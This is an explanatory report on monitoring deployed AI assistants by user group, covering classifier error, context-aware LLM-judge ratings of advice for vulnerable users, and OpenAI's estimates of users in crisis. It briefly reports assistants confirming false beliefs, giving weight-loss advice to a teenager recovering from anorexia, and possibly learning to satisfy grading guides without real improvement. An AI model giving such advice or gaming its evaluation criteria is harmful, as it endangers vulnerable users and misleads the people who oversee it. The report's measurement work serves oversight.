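# Which Groups of Users to Monitor in General-Purpose AI Assistants

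## What it means to monitor a group of users

A general-purpose AI assistant is a computer program that answers requests in ordinary language on almost any subject. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Each is built around a model, which is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and other data. The company adds a chat window, web search, filters and other parts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, such as GPT-5, from the system people use, such as ChatGPT.

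In a chat, the assistant produces text and the user decides what to do with it. The same assistant can also work as an agent, taking steps on the user's behalf, such as editing files or filling in a web form, with little human supervision. Unlike a mistake in a chat, an agent's mistake may do damage without passing through a person first.

The maker of a general-purpose AI assistant cannot list its users or their purposes in advance. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS study for the Virginia legislature, cites Pew surveys which found that about half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI and several academic institutions, sorted conversations by topic and found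 that nearly 80% were about "practical guidance", "seeking information" or "writing". These categories are broad enough to cover requests as different as a training plan and a question about a lump on the body.

A chatbot's marketing is also not enough to identify its users. Some chatbots are sold as companions and others as tools for work, but 14% of American adults in the Pew survey used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. JCOTS concludes that the distinction between the two kinds of product matters little for policy.

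### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Companies test a model before release by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and by asking testers to provoke bad behaviour. Post-deployment monitoring is repeated measurement of how a system behaves in real use after release, and of the effects of that behaviour. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines the post-deployment period as starting as soon as a system goes into at least partial working operation.

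*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that tests before release rest on assumptions about what users will do. Real users behave differently. The same input can also produce different outputs each time, which makes a clean test result weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe a case where tests missed a problem that arose when researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

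Agents widen the gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that an agent's surroundings can change during a session and that its actions have consequences that someone may need to fix.

However, a company can usually see only the conversation, not what happened afterwards. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes tracking real health outcomes as a long-term hope, because separate organisations hold the records and privacy is an obstacle. In practice, most monitoring grades the response and uses a bad one as a proxy for harm. How well a bad response indicates harm depends heavily on who received it, which companies often don't know. Participants in NIST's 2025 workshops named this as a gap, and one wanted to learn who was using a system, "children, elder care, doctors, offices", because the answer "changes the stakes".

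### What an average leaves out

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 40 are with people in crisis and 960 are with everybody else. The assistant gives a bad response in 10 of the 40 and in 12 of the 960. Its overall rate of bad responses is only 2.2%, but the rate among people in crisis is 25%, twenty times the 1.25% for everybody else.

Now suppose an update cuts the majority's bad responses from 12 to 6 but adds four in the crisis group. The overall rate drops to 2.0%. Anyone watching only that number would call the update an improvement, even though the rate for people in crisis has risen from 25% to 35%.

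There is some evidence that assistants treat groups this unevenly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested chatbots in conversations with simulated users, some with a mental-health vulnerability and some psychologically healthy. Both groups had the same six kinds of purpose for using the chatbots. The study scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (nothing concerning) to 10 (clearly harmful), and conversations with the vulnerable users scored significantly worse. Because the users were simulated, the result cannot show how often such conversations occur in real life.

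An assistant can put some users at risk even when it gives everyone the same answer. *Safe for Whom?*, by Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, describes two hypothetical people who ask how to get in shape for a big event. One is a healthy 27-year-old runner with a supportive family. The other is 17, has few friends, and has just finished treatment for anorexia. Both get the same sensible-looking advice about a moderate calorie deficit and losing one or two pounds a week. The advice is fine for the runner but could help start a relapse in the teenager, and a reviewer who sees only the text can't tell the two cases apart.

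### Demographic and situational groups

A group, or stratum in statistics, is a set of users or conversations whose results are counted separately. Demographic groups share a lasting personal trait, such as sex, ethnicity or nationality. Situational groups share a circumstance or goal, such as being in crisis or new to a subject.

People can belong to a situational group very briefly. Someone who asks for a recipe at noon, writes in despair that night, and asks for help with work emails the next morning is in the crisis group for only one conversation.

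In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) make an ethical argument that vulnerability depends on a person's circumstances and the type of harm. Someone in no particular danger can be at serious risk within months if their marriage ends, they lose their job or they receive a bad diagnosis. The same person may be hard to mislead about facts but easily drawn into an attachment. Lists of vulnerable groups also have no natural end, and the groups overlap. The paper's example is a 78-year-old user who has heart failure, lives alone and is grieving for a spouse. A system that must put this user in one category will either choose arbitrarily or apply the strictest available rule.

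Overlap is common in practice too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI assistant, found that severe vulnerability often appeared as several burdens at once, in different parts of a person's life. The study also covers support networks and self-harm risk. Some features of a situation, such as isolation, are associated with a higher rate of harm without being harms themselves. They are usually called amplifying factors.

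Overlap between groups is a much smaller problem for counting than for rules. One conversation can go into three separate counts, as long as nobody reports their sum as a number of people.

Xu and colleagues want to keep using groups, mainly because of minors. They worry most that thousands of ordinary conversations will teach a child what a relationship is, with no sign of this in any single conversation. A monitor that looks for cues would miss this risk, so it has to use age instead. They summarize their approach as "groups indicate where to look; situations determine what to do". This is a good principle, but it comes from philosophy, and data are needed to test whether situational groups identify more harm than demographic ones.

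Five groups come up again and again in the evidence on assistants:

- people in crisis, meaning acute distress that may include thoughts of suicide or a loss of contact with reality
- minors, here people under 18
- non-native speakers, who use the assistant in a language other than their first
- people with low literacy, who read or write with difficulty
- novices who act on advice, such as a patient who follows a medical answer or a beginner who lets an agent change a program, without the knowledge to spot an error

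Crisis and inexperience are situations, and being a minor is a demographic trait, though a temporary one. Language falls between the two, since a Kazakh speaker who struggles in English belongs to the group only while she is using English.

There is little public usage data on several of these groups. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage growth in their share of users since July 2023. It assigns each user the language they use in the most messages, so a Kazakh speaker who writes mostly in English counts as an English user. The series excludes minors. The economist David Deming noted in an article from Harvard (2025) that the analysis behind *How People Use ChatGPT* also excluded them.

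### Five measures and one table

Nobody can read a billion people's conversations, so they are sorted by a classifier, a model that assigns a message, conversation or account to a category. To assess the quality of responses, companies and researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to rate or label text. Both make mistakes. In the example below, an imaginary classifier tries to find the 40 conversations from people in crisis among the same 1,000.

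| | Flagged by the classifier | Not flagged | Total | Bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Not in crisis | 48 | 912 | 960 | 12 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 | 22 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations in a stated period that belong to the group. The harm rate is the share of the group's conversations in which a defined bad response or outcome occurs. If 40 of 1,000 conversations belong to the group and 10 of those 40 have such a response or outcome, the prevalence is 4% and the harm rate is 25%.

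The other measures describe the classifier. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of members that it finds (30 of 40, or 75%). Specificity is the share of non-members that it leaves out (912 of 960, or 95%). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that belong to the group (30 of 78, or about 38%).

Most of the flags are wrong despite the 95% specificity, because 5% of the large majority outside the group is more people than 75% of the small minority in it. With 4 true members instead of 40, the same classifier would find 3 of them and flag about 50 other people, for a precision of around 6%. OpenAI faces this problem when it estimates how many ChatGPT users are in crisis, because they make up well under 1% of weekly users.

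False flags also distort the harm rate. Suppose an analyst treats the 78 flagged conversations as the crisis group and counts the bad responses among them. If flagged and unflagged conversations go wrong equally often within each row of the table, the analyst will find about 8, a harm rate of roughly 10%. The true rate is 25%. The measured rate is lower because most of the flagged conversations are false flags, which go wrong less often.

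### Messages, conversations and accounts

Each of these measures needs a unit, which can be the message, the conversation or the account. (An agent's conversation usually corresponds to a task.) The choice can change a result by an order of magnitude. For example, 100 accounts might each hold ten conversations of ten messages in a week, and one user might send five messages that show signs of suicidal thinking, all in one conversation. The prevalence would then be 1% of accounts, 0.1% of conversations and 0.05% of messages.

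The measured size of a situational group also depends on the period, because people pass in and out of these groups. The share of accounts with at least one crisis conversation will be higher over a year than over a week.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people. According to Radar Digital, Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they counted logged-in users by their credentials and everyone else by browser cookies. A person who has two accounts or clears their cookies can be counted twice. A parent and child who share a login are counted as one user, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to count minors.

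The right unit to monitor depends on the harm. A dangerous dose shows up in a single message, but emotional dependence builds over weeks, and Xu and colleagues argue that it is visible only across the whole relationship. Measuring it requires linking a person's conversations over time, which is more intrusive than looking at each one separately.

### Counting a group and acting on a person

Once a classifier has placed a conversation in a group, a company can simply count it, or it can change what the user receives. For example, it can show a crisis line, restrict some content, or make an agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything.

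Errors in a count are often repairable. If the company has checked its classifier against a sample that experts labelled by hand, it knows the recall and the specificity, and it can work backwards from the 7.8% of conversations that the classifier flagged. With *p* for the true prevalence:

0.078 = 0.75 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.04.

Correcting the count for recall and specificity recovers the true 4%, even though most of the individual flags were wrong. With real data, recall and specificity are also estimates, so the result has a margin of error. The correction doesn't help individual users if the company acts on the flags. In 48 conversations, the user gets treatment meant for someone else, and in 10 others, a user in crisis gets nothing.

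How much harm a classifier's mistake does depends on the action involved. Adding an unnecessary phone number to the end of an answer does very little harm. Locking an adult out of part of a product does more, and missing a suicidal user may lead to a death. A sensible company would set its classifier differently for each action.

Inferring gender from first names is a reasonable way to follow a trend, but using those inferences to give one particular user a different answer would be hard to defend. The economists in the Harvard article wanted to know whether the gender gap among ChatGPT users was closing, so they looked at whether users had typically masculine or feminine names. In early 2023, roughly 80% of weekly active users had typically masculine names. OpenAI still publishes shares of messages by this measure, and by self-reported age.

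The privacy risks differ too. A count can use a sample of conversations without names, and the company can discard each label once it has added it to the total. Counting still carries some risk. Rao and colleagues cite a trade-off between privacy and granularity, in which figures for narrower groups are more useful but make it easier to work out who is in the group. One way to limit this risk is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that published results barely change when one person's records are removed. Some monitoring tools release only aggregates, while others run entirely inside the company and rely on other safeguards.

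To take action on an individual user, a company has to label an identifiable conversation or account while the person is using the assistant, and it may be tempted to keep that label. Xu and colleagues would have such assessments expire when the situation ends, because a stored label permanently marks a person for one bad night.

A company may have good reason to track a group even when it should be slow to change how the assistant responds to its members. This is probably true of users with low literacy. Few people would object to a monthly figure for how often the assistant fails users who write with difficulty, but many would object if it switched to simpler words because of a user's spelling.

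## The same advice rated with and without knowledge of the user

*Safe for Whom?*, which compares the runner and the teenager, is also the most direct test of whether the same answer is more dangerous for some users than for others. Kempermann and colleagues released it in December 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. They collected advice from three assistants and had a language model rate the safety of the same advice twice, once without information about the user and once with a description of them.

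The researchers measured what they call user-welfare safety, meaning how far advice is "safe for individual users when acted upon", given their circumstances and vulnerabilities. The harm can be financial, psychological or physical. The definition excludes help with a cyberattack, because that is dangerous no matter who asks. A rating is context-blind if the judge sees only the conversation, and context-aware if the judge also has a profile of the user.

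### How the ratings changed

Kempermann and colleagues gathered 1,452 Reddit posts about health and 1,248 about money, then used language models to pick out requests for advice and turn them into short, general questions. Two researchers chose six questions for each of eight themes, including debt, home buying, weight and substance use. None of the questions contained personal details.

People with postgraduate degrees who said they had worked in healthcare or financial advice described imaginary users with low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 factors, such as age, income, health and social network, and a highly vulnerable user had several problems that made one another worse. The researchers kept three profiles at each level for each theme.

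GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing the profiles. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each answer on the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the adequacy of safeguards such as warnings and referrals. It used these ratings to derive an overall score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The table shows the average overall scores.

| Subject and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
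|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

When the judge was given the user's profile, the score for high-vulnerability users fell by 1.8 to 2.2 points, from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The score for low-vulnerability users rose a little. For medium-vulnerability users, the score for health advice fell by between half a point and a point, while the score for financial advice hardly changed. A judge with no profile seems to assume that the user is doing reasonably well.

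### An inheritance and a credit card debt

One of the paper's examples is James, who is 42 and raises two children alone on about $18,000 a year from delivery driving and odd jobs. He has no savings and owes $3,500 on a high-interest credit card. He asks whether to invest or save a small inheritance.

The advice is to first put the full amount in a high-yield savings account or a money market fund while he thinks. After that, he should build an emergency fund, pay off any debt with an annual interest rate above 7% or 8%, and invest whatever he won't need for at least five years.

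This advice would suit another client in the same dataset, who earns $185,000 a year and has $85,000 in savings and no credit card debt. That client loses nothing by waiting, but James would lose money. Kempermann and colleagues put the interest on his card at more than 20% and on savings at about 4%, so on $3,500 he would pay at least $700 a year and earn $140, a net loss of at least $560 a year, or about $47 a month. They also worry that terms like "T-bills" and "CD ladders" would overwhelm him and make him put off the decision.

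The judge rated this kind of answer 5 without the user's profile and 2 or 3 with it. The lower rating seems harsh in James's case. The answer does tell him to pay off the card, just one step later than it should, and a month's delay would cost him about $50.

The health example is much more worrying. Aisha is 17 and, like the teenager in the earlier comparison, is recovering from anorexia. She asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The assistant tells her to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist every two weeks, and eat less if the numbers stop falling. Habits like these can trigger a relapse, and the assistant mentions disordered eating only in the last line of its answer.

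### Adding facts to the question

Real users may volunteer some of this information. In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new answers. They added the facts in two different orders, based on two rankings of the 14 factors. Ten professionals per theme ranked the factors by how much each matters for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

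With five facts disclosed, the context-aware score for high-vulnerability users rose from about 3 to almost 4. In finance, the gap between the two ratings narrowed from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9, so 38% to 51% of it remained, depending on the model. In health, the gap narrowed from 2.2 to 1.4 for Claude and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini, so more than 60% remained. The paper calls the effect of disclosure "minimal", which understates the improvement in finance.

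Some of the remaining gap is probably noise. The figures appear to ignore which score is higher, since Claude's health advice for low-vulnerability users shows a gap of 0.9 even though the average scores differ by only 0.1. In finance, the average scores for medium-vulnerability users were also close, yet a gap of about 0.5 remains after five facts. The 0.7 to 0.9 left for high-vulnerability users in finance is not far above that. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the 1.3 to 1.4 left for them in health.

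The order of the facts made no significant difference because the two rankings were similar. On average, they shared 4.5 of their top five factors in health and 3.75 in finance. On this evidence, people would mention most of what professionals want to know.

However, this is only what people say they would mention. The prompts also disclosed each fact in full, so if "health status" was among the five facts, the prompt included everything the profile listed under that heading. A real teenager might give her age and leave out her anorexia. Supplying the right details is hard even for people with nothing to hide. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that models' performance at assessing medical scenarios fell by more than half when lay people acted out the scenarios.

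The professionals' rankings also provide some evidence for situational groups. Income, savings, debt and family situation were in the top five for every financial theme, and health status and family situation were in the top five for every health theme. Age appeared on five of the eight lists, gender came fifth on two, and ethnicity and religion appeared on none.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

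The result follows partly from how vulnerability was defined. Professionals had to describe the risks that unsafe advice would pose to each client, and clients with several compounding risks were classed as highly vulnerable. The judge could therefore be expected to find the advice less safe for these clients.

The judge's instructions could explain part of the drop, because they allowed it to subtract a point for a highly vulnerable user and add one for a user with low vulnerability. Even if the judge subtracted that point every time, 0.8 to 1.2 points of the drop would remain. The difference of 2.3 to 2.6 points between low- and high-vulnerability users is weaker evidence, because the instructions could account for up to 2 of those points.

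Another problem is that o3 was the only judge, and the researchers did not validate its scores against those of human experts. If o3 were always too lenient, most of the error would cancel out because it gave both ratings. But if it overreacted to a sad life story, the error would affect only the rating made with knowledge of the user and would distort the difference between the two.

Measured against clinicians, LLM judges are sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), four LLM judges decided whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. They approved 66% to 84% of a 50-answer sample, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. By contrast, the LLM judge in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scored clinical safety 0.95 points lower than clinicians did. Judges also differ from one another. In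 *VEILED-SH* (2026), three judges checked responses about self-harm against policies written for particular user profiles, and the shares they fully approved differed by up to 7.8 percentage points.

*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a judge can make sensible use of a profile. The benchmark contains 92,908 scenarios with student profiles, and ten experts rated 4,000 of them. The rank correlation with the experts' safety scores was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.72 for GPT-4o. These judges put answers in roughly the same order as the experts, but this doesn't show that a score of 3 from a judge is equivalent to a 3 from an expert.

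Kempermann and colleagues asked for questions whose safest answer depends heavily on the person's circumstances, so the two-point drop does not apply to requests in general. Their result also doesn't show how often vulnerable people ask such questions. Measuring that requires real conversations, like those in *Who's in Charge?*.

Finally, each test stopped after one answer. The answer James received ended with an offer of tailored guidance if he shared the amount and his debts, and his reply might have fixed the problem. *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, by Wu, Sun and colleagues, found that giving six models the user's background raised their average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5. A system that first asked the user an average of 2.7 questions about their background improved scores by up to 31.6%. A single-turn test therefore probably overstates the danger from an assistant that asks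 good questions.

### The same comparison with real users

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, repeated the comparison with real users. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Each profile consisted of what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, so ChatGPT could in principle have known all of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview judged the answers using nearly the same instructions as o3. A conversation counted as high-risk if its worst answer scored 3 or lower.

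Without the user's profile, the judge rated 29.3% of the 5,657 conversations with a usable history as high-risk. With the profile, it rated 44.9% as high-risk. Of the roughly 4,000 conversations rated low-risk without the profile, about 1,030 (25.8%) became high-risk with it, while only about 150 changed from high-risk to low-risk. The average score fell by 0.7 points, much less than in the original experiment, but these were ordinary users, while the original experiment used clients designed to be highly vulnerable.

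Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises to a user in India who wanted to tone their muscles. The judge rated this advice 6 without the user's background, and 1 when given the information that the user had had surgery on the small intestine and could get a hernia. Across the four countries, the share of fitness conversations rated high-risk rose from 28–38% to 55–68% when the judge had the user's background.

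Roy Chowdhury and Garimella kept the rule about adding or subtracting a point but tested whether it explained their result. The rule affects only the overall score, yet the separate ratings of likelihood, severity and safeguards also got worse in all four countries. The rule is therefore not the whole explanation, though it may have made the drop larger.

The paper does not rule out that the judge overreacted to worrying profiles. One author read 128 conversations that the judge had rated high-risk without seeing a profile and found a concrete failure in each, but the paper reports no such check on the ratings made with a profile. The sample also consists of crowdworkers, and the conversations with a usable history were already riskier than average.

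Two points is probably an overestimate of how much vulnerability affects the safety of advice. But the effect was in the same direction with a different judge and with real people, so o3 or the invented clients are unlikely to explain it.

In the replication, age and gender had little to do with risk when profiles were left out, except in Nigeria, where 27.7% of women's conversations were high-risk versus 10.0% of men's. Risk varied far more with the purpose of the conversation. Of the conversations about a specific condition and its care, 40% to 48% were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information.

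Once the judge had the profiles, conversations with users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk category as those with users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute this to the chronic conditions, medication and distress that older users had mentioned. If so, age is a rough proxy for these circumstances, and it would be better to monitor for them directly.

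### What a transcript leaves out

Someone who reviews a single conversation has no profile of the user, like the judge in the ratings without a profile. If the ratings with a profile are correct, about 91% of the donated conversations that this judge rated as risky were risky, but it identified only about 59% of all the risky ones.

A company could correct its total for this, as in the earlier crisis-classifier example, but it would need a separate correction for each topic. Rating conversations with knowledge of the user's profile raised the high-risk share by 26 to 30 percentage points for fitness, but by only 6 to 16 points for the topics that already looked risky.

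Raters who don't know the user can miss flaws in an answer even when they read it carefully. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether LLM judges can tell if an answer makes proper use of what a user has said before. In one example, a mother who has repeatedly mentioned her daughter's severe peanut allergy is choosing a gym. The answer is fluent and helpful but ignores the allergy, and "nothing in the response signals that anything is missing".

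The same thing happens outside health and finance. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) examined 250 chatbot responses to questions about abuse carried out through technology and classed 19.6% as damaging. The damaging recommendations often looked like ordinary security advice, but following them could provoke the abuser or destroy evidence.

Some evaluations leave this out by design. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 models through conversations with simulated users, but assessed whether an assistant met a user's need only after the user expressed it. This is a fair way to grade the assistant, but a count made this way would miss Aisha if she never mentioned her anorexia.

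A company can look for the missing fact in the user's earlier conversations, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella did. This requires reading and keeping more health information, so they suggest profiles that expire or stay on the user's device. The method also fails for new users, and only 19% to 60% of the health conversations, depending on the country, came after the user had revealed anything relevant.

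Testing common answers against invented user profiles requires no personal data. It can show which answers are dangerous and for whom, but not how many people at risk received them.

The assistant can also ask the user about eating disorders, for example, before it gives a diet plan. The answer is then in the transcript, where both the assistant and the monitor can use it. The monitor can also count how often the assistant gives risky advice without asking.

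## ChatGPT users in crisis: estimating something rare

OpenAI can search transcripts for people who tell ChatGPT that they want to die, so it doesn't need a separate profile to look for them. But these people are rare, so even small classifier errors can badly distort the count.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, how many may be planning suicide, and how many seem unusually attached to ChatGPT (OpenAI calls this emotional reliance). Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a state of extreme energy and confidence, often with little sleep.

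| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the shares into head counts of 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with signs of suicidal intent and 1.2 million who may be too attached to the chatbot. The same shares of today's 1.2 billion users would be 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million respectively, but we can't assume the shares have stayed the same.

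Adding the three user shares gives 0.37%, which is too high because some users show more than one type of risk. The true total lies between 0.15% and 0.37%.

The two suicide figures differ in definition as well as unit. A user counts only if a conversation contains explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A message counts if it contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, with or without a plan. A man who writes that his family would be better off without him might add to the message figure but not the user figure.

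This makes the columns hard to compare. The user share is seven times the message share for psychosis or mania, five times for emotional reliance, and only three times for suicide. The broader message definition would lower the suicide ratio by itself. Suicidal users may also devote more of their messages to the subject, but OpenAI gives no figure that separates the two explanations. The share of users with any sign of suicidal thinking could be well above 0.15%.

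### How OpenAI made the estimates

For each subject, OpenAI starts with a written guide, which it calls a taxonomy. The guide describes the signs to look for and what good and bad responses look like. Outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions. An automated system then searches live traffic for matching conversations. OpenAI uses the same guides to track ChatGPT's responses and to train the model to give better ones.

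These distinctions take judgment. The guide to emotional reliance separates healthy use from attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A user who says that ChatGPT is easier to talk to than her sister could fit either description, and the classifier's only input is the text.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, analysed responses or rated them. When clinicians judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two people judging at random would agree on 50% of responses if each approved half of them, and on 68% if each approved 80%.

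The agreement figure also measures how often clinicians agree about ChatGPT's responses. Estimates of prevalence depend on judging whether a user is in crisis, and OpenAI published no figure for how often clinicians agree on that.

Real cases are so rare that OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 conversations per subject, chosen because they are likely to produce bad responses. On suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 complied with the guide 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI makes clear that these conversations are hard cases, so the 9% failure rate on the suicide test does not mean that ChatGPT failed 9% of suicidal users.

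Anthropic's results for its model Claude Opus 4.5 varied considerably with the test used. The model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk and in 86% of longer scenarios. When it took over real conversations that older Claude models had begun, sometimes badly, it responded appropriately in 91% of them. None of these figures measures the harm rate among the model's real users in crisis.

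### Why 99% specificity is too low

OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false flags. The company did not publish the system's recall or specificity with the estimates, so the error rates below are hypothetical.

If 0.15% of a million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a classifier with 90% recall finds 1,350 of those 1,500 users. With 99.9% specificity, it also flags about 1,000 of the other 998,500 users, so its precision is about 57%. With 99% specificity, it flags almost 10,000 of the others, and precision falls to about 12%.

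The same classifier would do worse on OpenAI's smaller groups, and worst on individual messages.

| Group | Prevalence | Precision at 99.9% specificity | Precision at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 57% | 12% |
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 39% | 6% |
| Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 31% | 4% |
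| Messages with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 8% | 1% |

The correction that recovered the true 4% in the earlier example also works here. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With *q* for the flagged share and *p* for the true prevalence, its general form is:

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example with 99.9% specificity, the classifier flags 0.235% of users, and the formula recovers the right answer:

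*p* = (0.00235 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00135 / 0.899 = 0.0015, or 0.15%.

Now suppose that the real specificity is 99.85%. The flagged share is the same, but the result is very different:

*p* = (0.00235 + 0.9985 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9985 − 1) = 0.00085 / 0.8985 = 0.000946, or about 0.09%.

One extra false flag per 2,000 users lowers the estimate by more than a third, or over 400,000 people among 800 million users. At a specificity of 99.765%, every flag would be false and the estimate would be zero. Errors in recall change the estimate less. If recall is 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises only from 0.15% to 0.17%.

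To measure specificity this precisely, clinicians would have to label about 16,000 randomly chosen users, enough to estimate a false-flag rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points. Only about 24 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning, too few to estimate recall well.

Labeling a sample of the flagged users takes less work and measures precision directly. Prevalence is then the flagged share times precision, divided by recall, or 0.235% × 57.5% / 90% = 0.15%. About 1,000 labels would give precision to within three percentage points. Recall is still hard to measure, because only about one in 6,650 unflagged users is a missed case. Reviewers can find more missed cases by concentrating on conversations that the classifier nearly flagged. OpenAI has not said whether it used either method or corrected the flagged share.

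### What the text can reveal

Even a perfect correction gives only what a clinician would have concluded from the text. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. They note that psychiatrists' highest-risk patients sometimes say the least, while people whose thoughts seem very disordered may pose no risk. OpenAI's 0.15% is therefore an estimate of the share of users who write certain things.

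Medical records would not solve this, at least for psychosis. Some clinicians and journalists use the term "AI psychosis" for delusions that a chatbot seems to have encouraged. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of such cases at one large medical center involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. A search for users with a known history of psychosis would probably have missed most of these patients. The figure may not hold at other centers, and it does not show how likely a first-episode patient is to be harmed.

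Morrin and colleagues want patients to be able to donate their transcripts, so that researchers can compare them with hospital admissions, changes in medication and records of self-harm. Privacy is an obstacle, but the comparison could show which signs in a conversation come before harm.

### The fall in bad responses

OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update reduced the rate of bad responses in live traffic by 65% for difficult mental-health conversations, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance, compared with the version of GPT-5 released on August 15. A bad response is any that does not fully comply with the guides, so a minor omission could count the same as encouraging a delusion.

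Clinicians who compared more than 1,800 responses found smaller improvements of 39% for psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 42% for emotional reliance and 52% for suicide and self-harm. Their baseline was GPT-4o, an older model, and they used difficult conversations, so their results cannot confirm or refute the 65–80%. OpenAI also trained the model on the same guides it used to define a bad response. This could also help explain the gap, because a model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much by a clinician's standards.

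A relative fall also means little without a starting rate, and OpenAI gave none for live traffic. If 10% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning received a bad response each week before the update, a 65% fall would leave 42,000 people a week still receiving one. With a starting rate of 1%, the number would be 4,200.

### No audit and no second measurement

Outsiders cannot check most of this. OpenAI's announcement mentions no independent audit and gives no sample size or margin of error for the prevalence estimates. The clinicians who rated the responses came from the company's own network. OpenAI does warn that its estimates "may change materially" and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

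The estimates are at least plausible. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and only some of them would tell a chatbot in any given week. Because such thoughts are this common, many of the people counted would have been in crisis anyway, so the estimates are not evidence that ChatGPT caused these crises.

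Platformer hoped for updated figures within a year. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. This is a loose reading of the data, since OpenAI's user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

ChatGPT can now use warning signs from earlier conversations to recognise a risk that is not apparent in the current one. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how short, temporary notes called "safety summaries" record these signs. In tests that spread the signs over several conversations, safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%, but OpenAI does not give the starting rate.

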